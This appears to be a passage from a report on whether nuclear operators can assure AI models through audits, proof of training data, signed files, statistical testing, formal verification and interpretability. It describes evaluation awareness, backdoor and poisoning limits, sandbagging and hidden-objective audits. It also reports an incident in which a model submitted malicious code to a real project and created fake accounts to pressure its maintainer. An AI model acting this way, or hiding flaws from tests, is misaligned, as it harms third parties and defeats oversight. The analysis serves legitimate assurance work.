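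Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, joining Anthropic in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The depth of access varies a good deal, even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

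The first assessment with deeper access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes one difference the access exposed between Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report called it plausible that the factor was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the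 models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is a good argument for access, because someone who had read only the public report could not have made that correction. But the published audit would not satisfy a British nuclear assessor, because Parkes expects the licensee to examine the evidence behind a certificate, and the audit omits the most informative evidence. An operator would have to get access for its own assessor or persuade the developer to release the unredacted findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

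No one has settled who should pay for this work, either. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

### Proving which data trained a model

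An auditor who receives a complete data set still has to trust that the developer trained the model on those data and nothing else. Repeating the whole training run would check this directly, but it is far too expensive to do often, and even a faithful repeat would give slightly different weights because of small random differences between runs on real hardware. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed a cheaper method, called proof of training data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

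1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item in the data set. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the item changes. The developer combines the hashes with a small random number into a single "seed". A public procedure turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
2. The developer trains the model in that order and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
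3. The auditor receives the data, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data match it.
5. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint remembers the data that supposedly came just before it.
6. The auditor looks for unusual jumps between checkpoints, repeats the training for a few segments, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

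The first step deals with attacks on an earlier scheme called proof of learning. A dishonest developer could start a fake training run from "random" weights that were secretly close to the finished model. It could also invent data, or reorder real data, to push the weights where it needed them. Under the new method, changing a single bit of the data changes both the starting weights and the order, so the developer can't tailor the data to starting weights or an order it has picked in advance.

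The fifth step relies on a habit of neural networks, which predict text they have just seen a little better than similar text they have never seen. For each item, the auditor calculates

memorization = average error on unseen data − error on this item

The average score for a segment of data is highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, then falls. If a developer made up a checkpoint, this peak is missing. Testing 1% of the data is enough to check for the peak. According to Choi and colleagues, the new tests take 1.3% of the computing used for the original training, and repeating segments takes more.

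A test of the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, used 18 checkpoints saved during training. The method caught a developer who joined two different training runs, one who invented checkpoints by averaging real ones, and one who claimed to have used more data than they had.

Hidden extra data are harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for memory of items it doesn't know about. Repeating the segment that contains them does work. In the experiments, it revealed an undeclared addition of 5% from a different source. But the auditor has to pick the right segment. Suppose that training has 18 segments and the auditor repeats three at random, at about a sixth of the cost of the whole run. If nine segments contain hidden data, the chance of hitting at least one is

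1 − (9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16) ≈ 90%

If only one segment does, the chance is 3/18, or 17%. A large addition to one segment also causes a visible jump in the weights, which shows the auditor where to look. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect small additions that plant a backdoor. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment would be far too few to notice. If an outsider had slipped those documents into the developer's declared data, the proof would still succeed, because the developer would have trained the model on the data it declared, including the poisoned documents.

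The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model produces much of its own data during training, so the developer cannot hash the full dataset beforehand. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023. Much of the argument between METR and Anthropic over Opus 4.6 was about the reinforcement learning stage.

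An auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training, and access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, but they present the tests as an opening proposal with no mathematical guarantee against cheating. Brundage and colleagues place proof of training at level 3, which is not yet feasible.

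### Hardware attestation and signed files

Hardware attestation would let the auditor repeat less of the computation. A chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a record of the software it loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. In principle this could cover reinforcement learning as well, because attestation records what ran and doesn't require a complete data set in advance.

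The auditor then has to trust the chips, so for level 4, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take some apart to look for tampering. The closest trial they mention involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It used protected areas of Nvidia chips so that each side could take part in an evaluation without exposing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The proposal reports no such trial for the full training of a leading model.

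Signed files are much simpler, and a nuclear supplier could use them now. The developer hashes the weights file and signs the hash with a private key. The operator hashes its own copy and checks the result against the signature. If they match, the operator has the file the developer signed. The developer can also sign a list of components, often called a bill of materials, which names the base model, data sets and software libraries.

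Guerra and Sheridan treated confidence in configuration management as essential even when a safety case rests mostly on evidence about the product, and signatures can provide some of that confidence with little effort. A list of components could also show that another model had generated some of the training data. Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment suggests that an assessor should want to know this. But a developer can sign an incomplete list, and if the model runs on the developer's servers, the operator has no file to hash. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical patterns in a model's answers to confirm that the deployed model is the one the auditors examined.

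### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose some of their safety practices. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the audit provisions in Illinois's. In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models.

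| Law or code | What the developer shows | To whom | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | The public | None required |
| | Risk assessments, and serious incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | The public and state officials | None required |
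| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus the results of an audit | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework and a report on each model | The EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

A framework is a company's own account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what one might contain, with headings for evaluation standards, monitoring after release, and independent external assessors.

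The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. MS Law Group, writing before the governor signed the bill, says auditors must assess whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must come out within 30 days, as the software distributor Carahsoft notes. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

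The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that those processes are "actually operating as intended". The international nuclear task force makes a similar demand. But the Illinois auditor checks the company mainly against a framework the company wrote itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that such frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority to make decisions.

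The three state laws also focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so a developer could pass every audit even if its model often misreads pressure gauges. None of these laws gives ONR or a British operator a right to the unredacted results.

### Does the process produce safe models?

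Audits and verifiable records do fairly well on the first two of the three tests for a substitute. They can target specific gaps. An audit can examine records that the operator has never seen, and a signature can confirm which version the operator has. They also differ from testing the finished product, provided that the auditor examines the process. They do worse on the third test, which requires someone to have shown that they work.

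An audit improves safety only if the company acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do. Of 179 outside findings that pointed to a significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response publicly linked to them. Some companies may have fixed problems without saying so, and the figure covers outside evaluations of all kinds, few of them full audits. An operator would still need the developer to show that it had corrected the faults and repeated enough of the checks, as ONR requires.

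Even a company that fixes everything and follows its process perfectly may have a poor process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", based on several arguments. One of these is that the specific training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Even if an auditor proved that Anthropic had used exactly those processes, this argument would still support only "somewhat unlikely", which is hard to turn into even a claim that the chance is 1 in 10.

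A long record of good models from the same process would help. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all five previous models were good enough, the next has a 6/7, or 86%, chance of being good enough too. But the formula assumes the products are comparable, and METR was unwilling to treat Opus 4.5 as strong assurance about its immediate successor.

Developers could get better evidence by experimenting on their development process. METR recommended that Anthropic attack its own review procedures to see what they miss, and keep some alignment tests away from the people who adjust the training, so that nobody can tune a model to pass them. An operator could also ask the developer to test each control it wants credit for with an experiment like O'Brien and colleagues' filtering study. A working proof of training could then confirm that the model on sale had gone through the same control as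 the models in the experiment.

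## Can independent testing carry the case alone?

An operator that can't get an audit or see the developer's records can still test the finished model. ONR would not accept tests as the whole case. It expects dutyholders to justify software mainly by "deterministic methods", such as following design standards and analysing the code, supported by statistical testing where appropriate. But ONR notes that statistical testing increases confidence in the process that produced the system, so a clean result slightly narrows the gap in the first leg.

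Independent testing can provide most of the evidence for a modest claim about a narrow model, but for a general model it runs into problems that more tests do not solve.

### A frozen narrow model at 1 in 100

Suppose an operator wants to claim that a model misses no more than 1 in 100 serious defects in weld radiographs. The operator freezes the model's weights. The films come from known equipment and weld types, so engineers can describe the operational profile. By the formula for failure-free tests, the model has to find the defect in all of 459 randomly drawn defective films to support the claim at 99% confidence. This test doesn't require access to the training data.

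Adelard is more pessimistic. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because the program behaves predictably between them. Neural networks have failed on inputs far from any expected boundary, so Adelard doubts that anyone can show that a set of tests is complete. This objection is strong against a claim that the model handles every film correctly, but weaker against a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100, which allows for unexplained failures anywhere as long as they are rare overall. Adelard itself thinks it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, since nobody can say precisely which inputs cause them.

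A model has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing the test. One that misses 1 defect in 200, half the claimed rate, has only a 10% chance of getting through 459 films without a miss. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is 63%. A 90% chance requires a miss rate of no more than about 1 in 4,400. The target for the weld model in ONR's sandbox is to detect nine defects in ten, so a model that just met it would miss about 46 of the 459.

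After a miss, British practice requires the supplier to fix the fault and start again. The tester also needs new films, because if the developers retrain the model in response to the films it got wrong, it may learn those films without improving on others, and the old set is no longer a fair sample. Three attempts would use up 1,377 defective films.

### Where would the films come from?

Good manufacturers produce few defects. If one weld in 200 had a serious defect, an operator would need films of about 92,000 welds to collect 459 defective ones, and the developers would want the same films for training. Buying images from elsewhere gives a larger set, but with a different mix of welds and defects. Adelard points out that real data are scarcest for plant faults and sensor failures, when the plant often relies most on the AI. Testers can generate such cases with a plant simulator, but the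 Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants the simulator validated too.

Someone also has to decide the right answer for each film. Adelard expects most AI test cases to need a human reviewer. At ten minutes a film, reviewing 459 films takes about 77 hours, which is manageable. The 46,050 tests for a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take one person more than four years.

The reviewers' mistakes matter more as the claim gets stronger. If they mislabel 1 film in 50, a perfect model would appear to fail about nine times in 459. An operator would notice those failures and investigate. But if the same reviewers had also labelled the training films and always overlooked one kind of faint crack, the model would learn to overlook it too and still score full marks, so the operator would probably not notice the problem.

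Developers often produce test data by setting aside part of the data they collected for training. Adelard accepts this as evidence that the model has learned its data, but not that the model will work in the plant, because any gap in the collection affects the training and test data equally. The operator therefore needs to draw its own test films from its plant.

A supplier's published scores also need careful reading. Suppose a model catches 99% of defects and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound welds. In a test set where half the welds are defective, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only 1 weld in 200 is defective, 33% of the same model's alarms are correct.

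An operator with a few hundred fresh, well-labelled examples could still support a claim of 1 in 100 for a narrow model without the developer's help. A claim of 1 in 10 needs only 44 examples.

### What changes with a general model

Now suppose the operator wants a language model to answer maintenance staff's questions about plant procedures. The same formula applies, but its conditions are much harder to meet.

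The operator has to know what people will ask. Suppose the model gets 0.2% of routine questions wrong and 5% of unusual ones. If a tenth of the questions are unusual, the overall error rate is 0.68%, which supports a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100. If staff find the tool useful for unusual problems and the share rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 1.64% and the claim is false, even though nobody has changed the model.

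Testers also have to recognise wrong answers. Adelard argues that without a complete specification nobody can identify every possible failure, and two experts may disagree about whether an answer that omits a minor precaution is wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong answers and miss the rest at random, the claim supported by 459 clean tests weakens only slightly, from at most 1 wrong answer in 100 to at most 1 in 80. If they always miss one kind of error, perhaps because it sounds plausible, the tests can't measure how often it occurs.

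New versions are a manageable obstacle for modest claims, because an operator could repeat 459 tests for each release with about two weeks of an expert's time. For a claim of 1 in 10,000, however, the developer would have replaced the model long before the reviewers finished.

Test questions that leaked into the training data can inflate a model's score, but an operator can mostly avoid this by writing its own questions and keeping them private. If it suspects a fifth of its questions have leaked, it can run 574 tests to get 459 fresh ones. The operator would also want a contract that stops the developer from training on questions sent to the developer's servers.

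### Failures that tests never trigger

All these problems make tests less informative, but most leave some chance of seeing a failure. Some failures never occur under test conditions. Examples include Daniels and Tudor's program that fails on 29 February, if nobody tests it with that date, and a language model with a secret trigger phrase.

The earlier example of a good system and a bad one left this possibility out. Suppose now that a system can be in one of three states:

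- good, with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 100,000
- bad, with a pfd of 1 in 1,000
- hidden, with failures in service that the tests never trigger

An assessor starts 90% sure that the system is good, and gives a 5% chance each to it being bad or hidden. The assessor updates these probabilities by multiplying each by the chance that such a system would pass, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. After 11,500 clean tests, the multipliers are about 0.89 for a good system, 0.00001 for a bad one and exactly 1 for a hidden one.

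| Clean tests | Good | Bad | Hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 4,600 | 94.5% | 0.06% | 5.5% |
| 11,500 | 94.1% | less than 0.0001% | 5.9% |
| 100,000 | 86.9% | practically zero | 13.1% |

Repeated passes quickly make it unlikely that a system has faults the tests can detect, but they do not rule out faults the tests miss. The probability of such hidden faults slowly rises as the passes accumulate, because even a good system would be expected to fail eventually, so a perfect record over 100,000 tests has started to look suspicious.

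The effect on the safety claim depends on how often the hidden failures occur in service. The next table gives the chance of failure on the next real demand after 11,500 tests without a failure.

| If a hidden system fails in service on | Overall chance of failure on the next demand |
| --- | --- |
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 in 14,700 |
| 1 demand in 100 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 demand in 10 | 1 in 170 |
| every demand | 1 in 17 |

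A 5% chance that a system has hidden failures would usually undermine a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but a claimed rate of 1 in 10 would still hold even if such a system always failed. This is probably the best argument for relying on tests alone at the lowest level of reliability.

The 5% still needs evidence to support it. If hidden systems fail on 1 demand in 100, an assessor who wants to claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has to start with a doubt of less than about 0.8%. No number of these tests can justify that figure, but evidence about development or from inside the model might. ONR advises dutyholders to consider adding a different technique when one is highly uncertain, and running the same tests for longer would not count as one.

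### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

A general model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so testing can miss failures for a reason that does not apply to conventional software.

Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to systematically measure how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored nine models by the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools).

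Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models in *EvalDetectBench* and corrected two weaknesses in the method. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation served a real need or seemed constructed to probe the model. They chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well on one could perform near chance on another.

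The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest:

| Developer | Scores, from the oldest model to the newest |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

These scores measure what the models can detect when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly. Some of this ability may be superficial. All the models rated real conversations as less test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

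There is some evidence that models also notice tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. They also cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by strengthening or suppressing its internal signs of test awareness. Test awareness therefore affects behaviour in at least some cases, though nobody has shown how often it would change a model's answers to questions about valves.

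If a model recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those, only about 46 of 459 clean tests would be evidence of how it behaves in service. Those 46 would support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 10, rather than 1 in 100. The operator would need about 4,600 clean tests to support the 1 in 100 claim, and if the model recognised every test, no number would be enough.

A narrow radiograph classifier has no concept of a test. Its output might still be affected by an incidental difference between test films and plant films, such as a different scanner, but the operator can prevent this by drawing the test films from the plant's normal supply.

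Operators could do something similar with a general model by testing it on real questions from staff. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed a version of this, in which they remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues tried it, they found that traces of the original model's style still affected the scores, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results. An assessor could reasonably ask for that figure before giving a clean result any weight.

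### The July 2026 incident at AISI

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a model that treated the real world as part of a test exercise, which weakened the case for trusting it. The more common worry is that a model will behave well in a test and badly in service.

AISI was testing how well models could attack computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests under permissive conditions to find out what models can do, including whether people could misuse them.

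On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical report, as quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

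Researchers at AISI then replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

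Anthropic had found something similar in September, when it investigated several cybersecurity incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

These tests involved hacking with the safeguards off, so the figure of 9 in 43 does not estimate how often a model would misbehave in a nuclear plant. But the same mistake could matter there, because plants hold many drills and have very few emergencies. A model that relied on those odds would classify almost any alarm as a drill, and an operator would have to show that this did not affect the model's advice.

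Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. In the three-state example, the newer models would be closer to the good state if the reason is training, and closer to the hidden state if it is awareness. Either would reduce attacks in the tests, so counting attacks can't show which is responsible.

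### Bad results are more informative than good ones

When a model can recognise tests, mainly its good results become weaker evidence. If it could have recognised a test and still failed, the failure is strong evidence against it. The one possible excuse is that the model behaved badly only because it thought nothing real was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to accept this excuse too readily, and to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results support this advice, since Mythos 5 attacked even where it could say that real people would be harmed.

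Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models for attempts to sabotage research and found no confirmed case. The result is evidence against frequent, careless sabotage, but much weaker evidence against sabotage that a model would attempt only when it saw no sign of a test.

Tests can therefore help an operator reject or compare models with far less testing than it takes to justify using one. If one model answers 1 question in 10 wrongly and another 1 in 50, then in 200 questions the first will make about 20 mistakes and the second about 4, which is enough to choose between them. Neither model has to answer every question correctly for this comparison, and any weakness in the questions affects both, though not necessarily equally.

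### Can wide commercial use count?

Developers of popular models can cite their enormous numbers of users, and METR gave some weight to public use in its review of Opus 4.6. Nuclear regulators also accept service history as evidence, but only under strict conditions.

The task force holds that operating experience alone is not enough to justify a safety system, or even a less important safety-related one. It gives a record of past use the same kind of credit as factory or site tests, but does not count it as evidence that the design is good or that the system does the right thing. The record therefore can't replace the missing evidence of how the system was produced, however long it is.

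The licensee also has to show that the record is relevant. A narrow model that another plant already uses could meet most of the conditions, but a general model would meet few.

| The task force's condition | The same narrow model at another plant | A general model in wide commercial use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same functions, input ranges and rates | Plausible if the welds and equipment are similar | Unlikely, because most users ask about other things |
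| Consistent version and configuration | Yes, if both plants froze the same weights | Only for the period since the developer last changed the model or its instructions |
| No safety-significant faults left out of the record | Possible if the operators share their records | Very hard, because users miss some wrong answers and report few of the rest |
| Unused parts have no effect on safety | Little to exclude | Hard to show, because the same weights produce every ability |

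The task force generally gives no credit for experience from non-safety applications unless very stringent conditions are met. It also requires information about malfunctions in other applications. So an operator that cited a model's commercial success would also have to account for its public failures, including any like the one at AISI.

Even a huge record of use may provide little evidence about how a model will perform at the plant. Suppose people have used a model a billion times, and one use in 100,000 resembles a question from the plant, which leaves 10,000 relevant uses. If users report only one wrong answer in a hundred, 10,000 uses without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 100 tests without an error. At 99% confidence, that would support a claim that the error rate is below roughly 1 in 22. The real proportions are unknown, which is itself a reason not to rely on the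 record.

An operator could collect better evidence by running the model alongside its staff without acting on the output. The questions or films would then come from the plant, in the right proportions, and the model's answers could be compared with the staff's decisions. Because the work would be real, the trial would also reduce the problem of test recognition. Adelard suggests a related arrangement for permanent use, in which the AI alerts a human operator when the two disagree and the human makes the final decision.

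The pace of such a trial depends on how often the plant needs the function. A weld shop that found one defective film a day would see 459 in 15 months. A protection system that had to act once a year would take 459 years to reach the same number, so its testers would have to go back to simulated demands.

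## Can examining a model's internals stand in for knowing how it was made?

Engineers can read a conventional program to find faults that only rare inputs trigger, so they don't have to rely on tests. Static analysis reports inconsistencies and undesirable constructions in the source code, such as a variable used before it has a value. ONR thinks static analysis can give strong confidence in software, although it finds only some systematic faults. For class 1 systems, ONR also wants the finished machine code translated back into a form that can be compared with the specification, to guard against erroneous or unwanted code.

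An operator with a copy of a model's weights might hope to do something similar. Training affects a model's behaviour only by changing its weights, so anything harmful the model learned from undisclosed data must be somewhere in the weights, but it is difficult to find.

### Why weights are harder to read than code

Much static analysis looks for constructions that are wrong in any program, such as a division by zero or a loop that never ends. A neural network contains very few such constructions. It multiplies, adds and applies a few fixed functions, and it carries out these steps correctly even when it misses a crack it was meant to detect. Every weight is a valid number, so an analyst can't use rules of good programming to identify which weights are wrong.

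Programmers leave clues to how a program works, such as variable names and modules, but a neural network's weights have no names, and the effect of each depends on many others. An analyst can try to prove that the whole network has a stated property, or to translate its internal numbers into concepts people understand. With a language model, an analyst can also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which doesn't require access to the weights.

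### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. The property most often verified is local robustness. If a model classes a film as defective, for example, the verifier might try to prove that the model would still do so if the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. There are far too many such variations to test individually, so the verifier covers them all at once by calculating how much each number inside the network can vary.

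Consider a toy network with one input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 2. The network computes two intermediate values and an output:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b + 0.5

The function max(0, …) replaces negative numbers with zero, and many real networks use it. Suppose the network reports a defect when y is above 0, and the verifier must prove that the network always reports a defect in this range.

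The simplest method works out the range of each value in turn and treats a and b as if they could vary separately. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. The lowest a minus the highest b, plus 0.5, gives −0.5, so the proof fails. But that combination can never occur, because when a is 0, x is also 0, so b is 0 too.

Splitting the range in half solves the problem:

| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Range calculated for y |
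| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

y is at least 0.5 in both halves, which proves the property. A verifier can also prove it without splitting if it writes its limits as formulas in x. When x is between 0 and 2, b is never more than x/2, so y is at least x − x/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5.

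The best tools use formulas of this kind and split the problem only where the formulas are too loose. Splitting can take a lot of computation. If 30 of a network's units could each be either zero or positive, there are up to 2^30 (about a billion) combinations to consider.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 track consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding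 a counterexample in 1,182.

An operator shouldn't expect the same success rate on its own model, because the people who proposed the problems chose them to be challenging but not hopeless. The networks were also small. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million weights. One set of problems used vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models, but these had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and were deliberately kept shallow and narrow. A language model with 70 billion weights is about a million times larger than these.

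Even with small networks, getting a proof means giving up some accuracy. One set of problems used image classifiers that a researcher had trained specifically to be provably robust. The table shows how three of these classifiers did on 10,000 test images each.

| Test images | Permitted change per pixel (out of 255) | Classified correctly | Also proved robust | Verifier ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
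| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats, so 57% is poor. The classifier trained to withstand larger changes was much less accurate overall.

Each of these proofs covers only one test image and the images very close to it, so it guarantees nothing about the next film from the plant. A verifier could check that film too, but it would show only that small changes to the image don't alter the model's answer. The model could still miss a crack in every version of the image.

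Properties that cover a whole range of operating conditions are more useful. Collins Aerospace contributed networks, with up to 262,000 weights, that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties require the prediction to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within given limits. A nuclear operator could ask for the same from a model that predicts pump wear. This would be the kind of "deterministic" evidence ONR prefers, and it would not require the developer's training records. However, somebody has to write the property down, which an engineer can do for pump wear, but nobody has a formula for what counts as a wrong answer to a question about plant procedures.

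One set of verification problems does involve language, but it shows how far verification is from covering a language model. A separate model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights then sorts these lists into two categories. The verifier can prove that the classifier puts every list within a given range in the same category, but the proof does not cover the conversion from words to numbers.

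Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner produced one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the tool in fourth place produced 94. ONR expects static analysis tools used for independent checks to be qualified and of proven design, but only a few verifiers have a record that might support such a case. The runner-up had no recorded errors, but its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so an assessor would have to decide what counts as a proven design for such a tool. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require a checkable proof for every property a tool reports as proved, which would make trust in the tool less important.

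### Extracting features and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers mean. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, because the model represents concepts as overlapping patterns across many numbers.

Researchers often separate these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, which is a second, simpler network.

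1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations, h, from one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to convert h into a much longer list of "features", f, and then to rebuild h from those features as accurately as possible.
3. The training minimises (h − rebuilt h)² + λ × (sum of f). The second term penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. The researchers choose λ to set how strong the penalty is.
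4. They look at the passages of text that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "criticism of government".

A circuit is a set of features that together produce some behaviour. To find one, researchers trace which features in earlier layers activate those in later ones. They then switch a feature off to check whether the model's output changes as they predicted, because a feature label based on a few dozen passages may be wrong.

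An assessor who uses this method and finds no feature for deceiving inspectors, for example, hasn't shown that the model lacks one. The autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and a pattern that was rare in the recorded text may not get its own feature.

### Blind audits of planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well such methods work by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such exercises with human teams. In one, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored, but with so few teams, the true miss rate could be as high as 75% at 95% confidence. In the other, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming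 on tests.

Exercises with human auditors are hard to repeat because the auditors learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They took Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which gave them 56 models to audit.

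The agent questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This method doesn't require reading the weights, although a developer's commercial service may not allow it.

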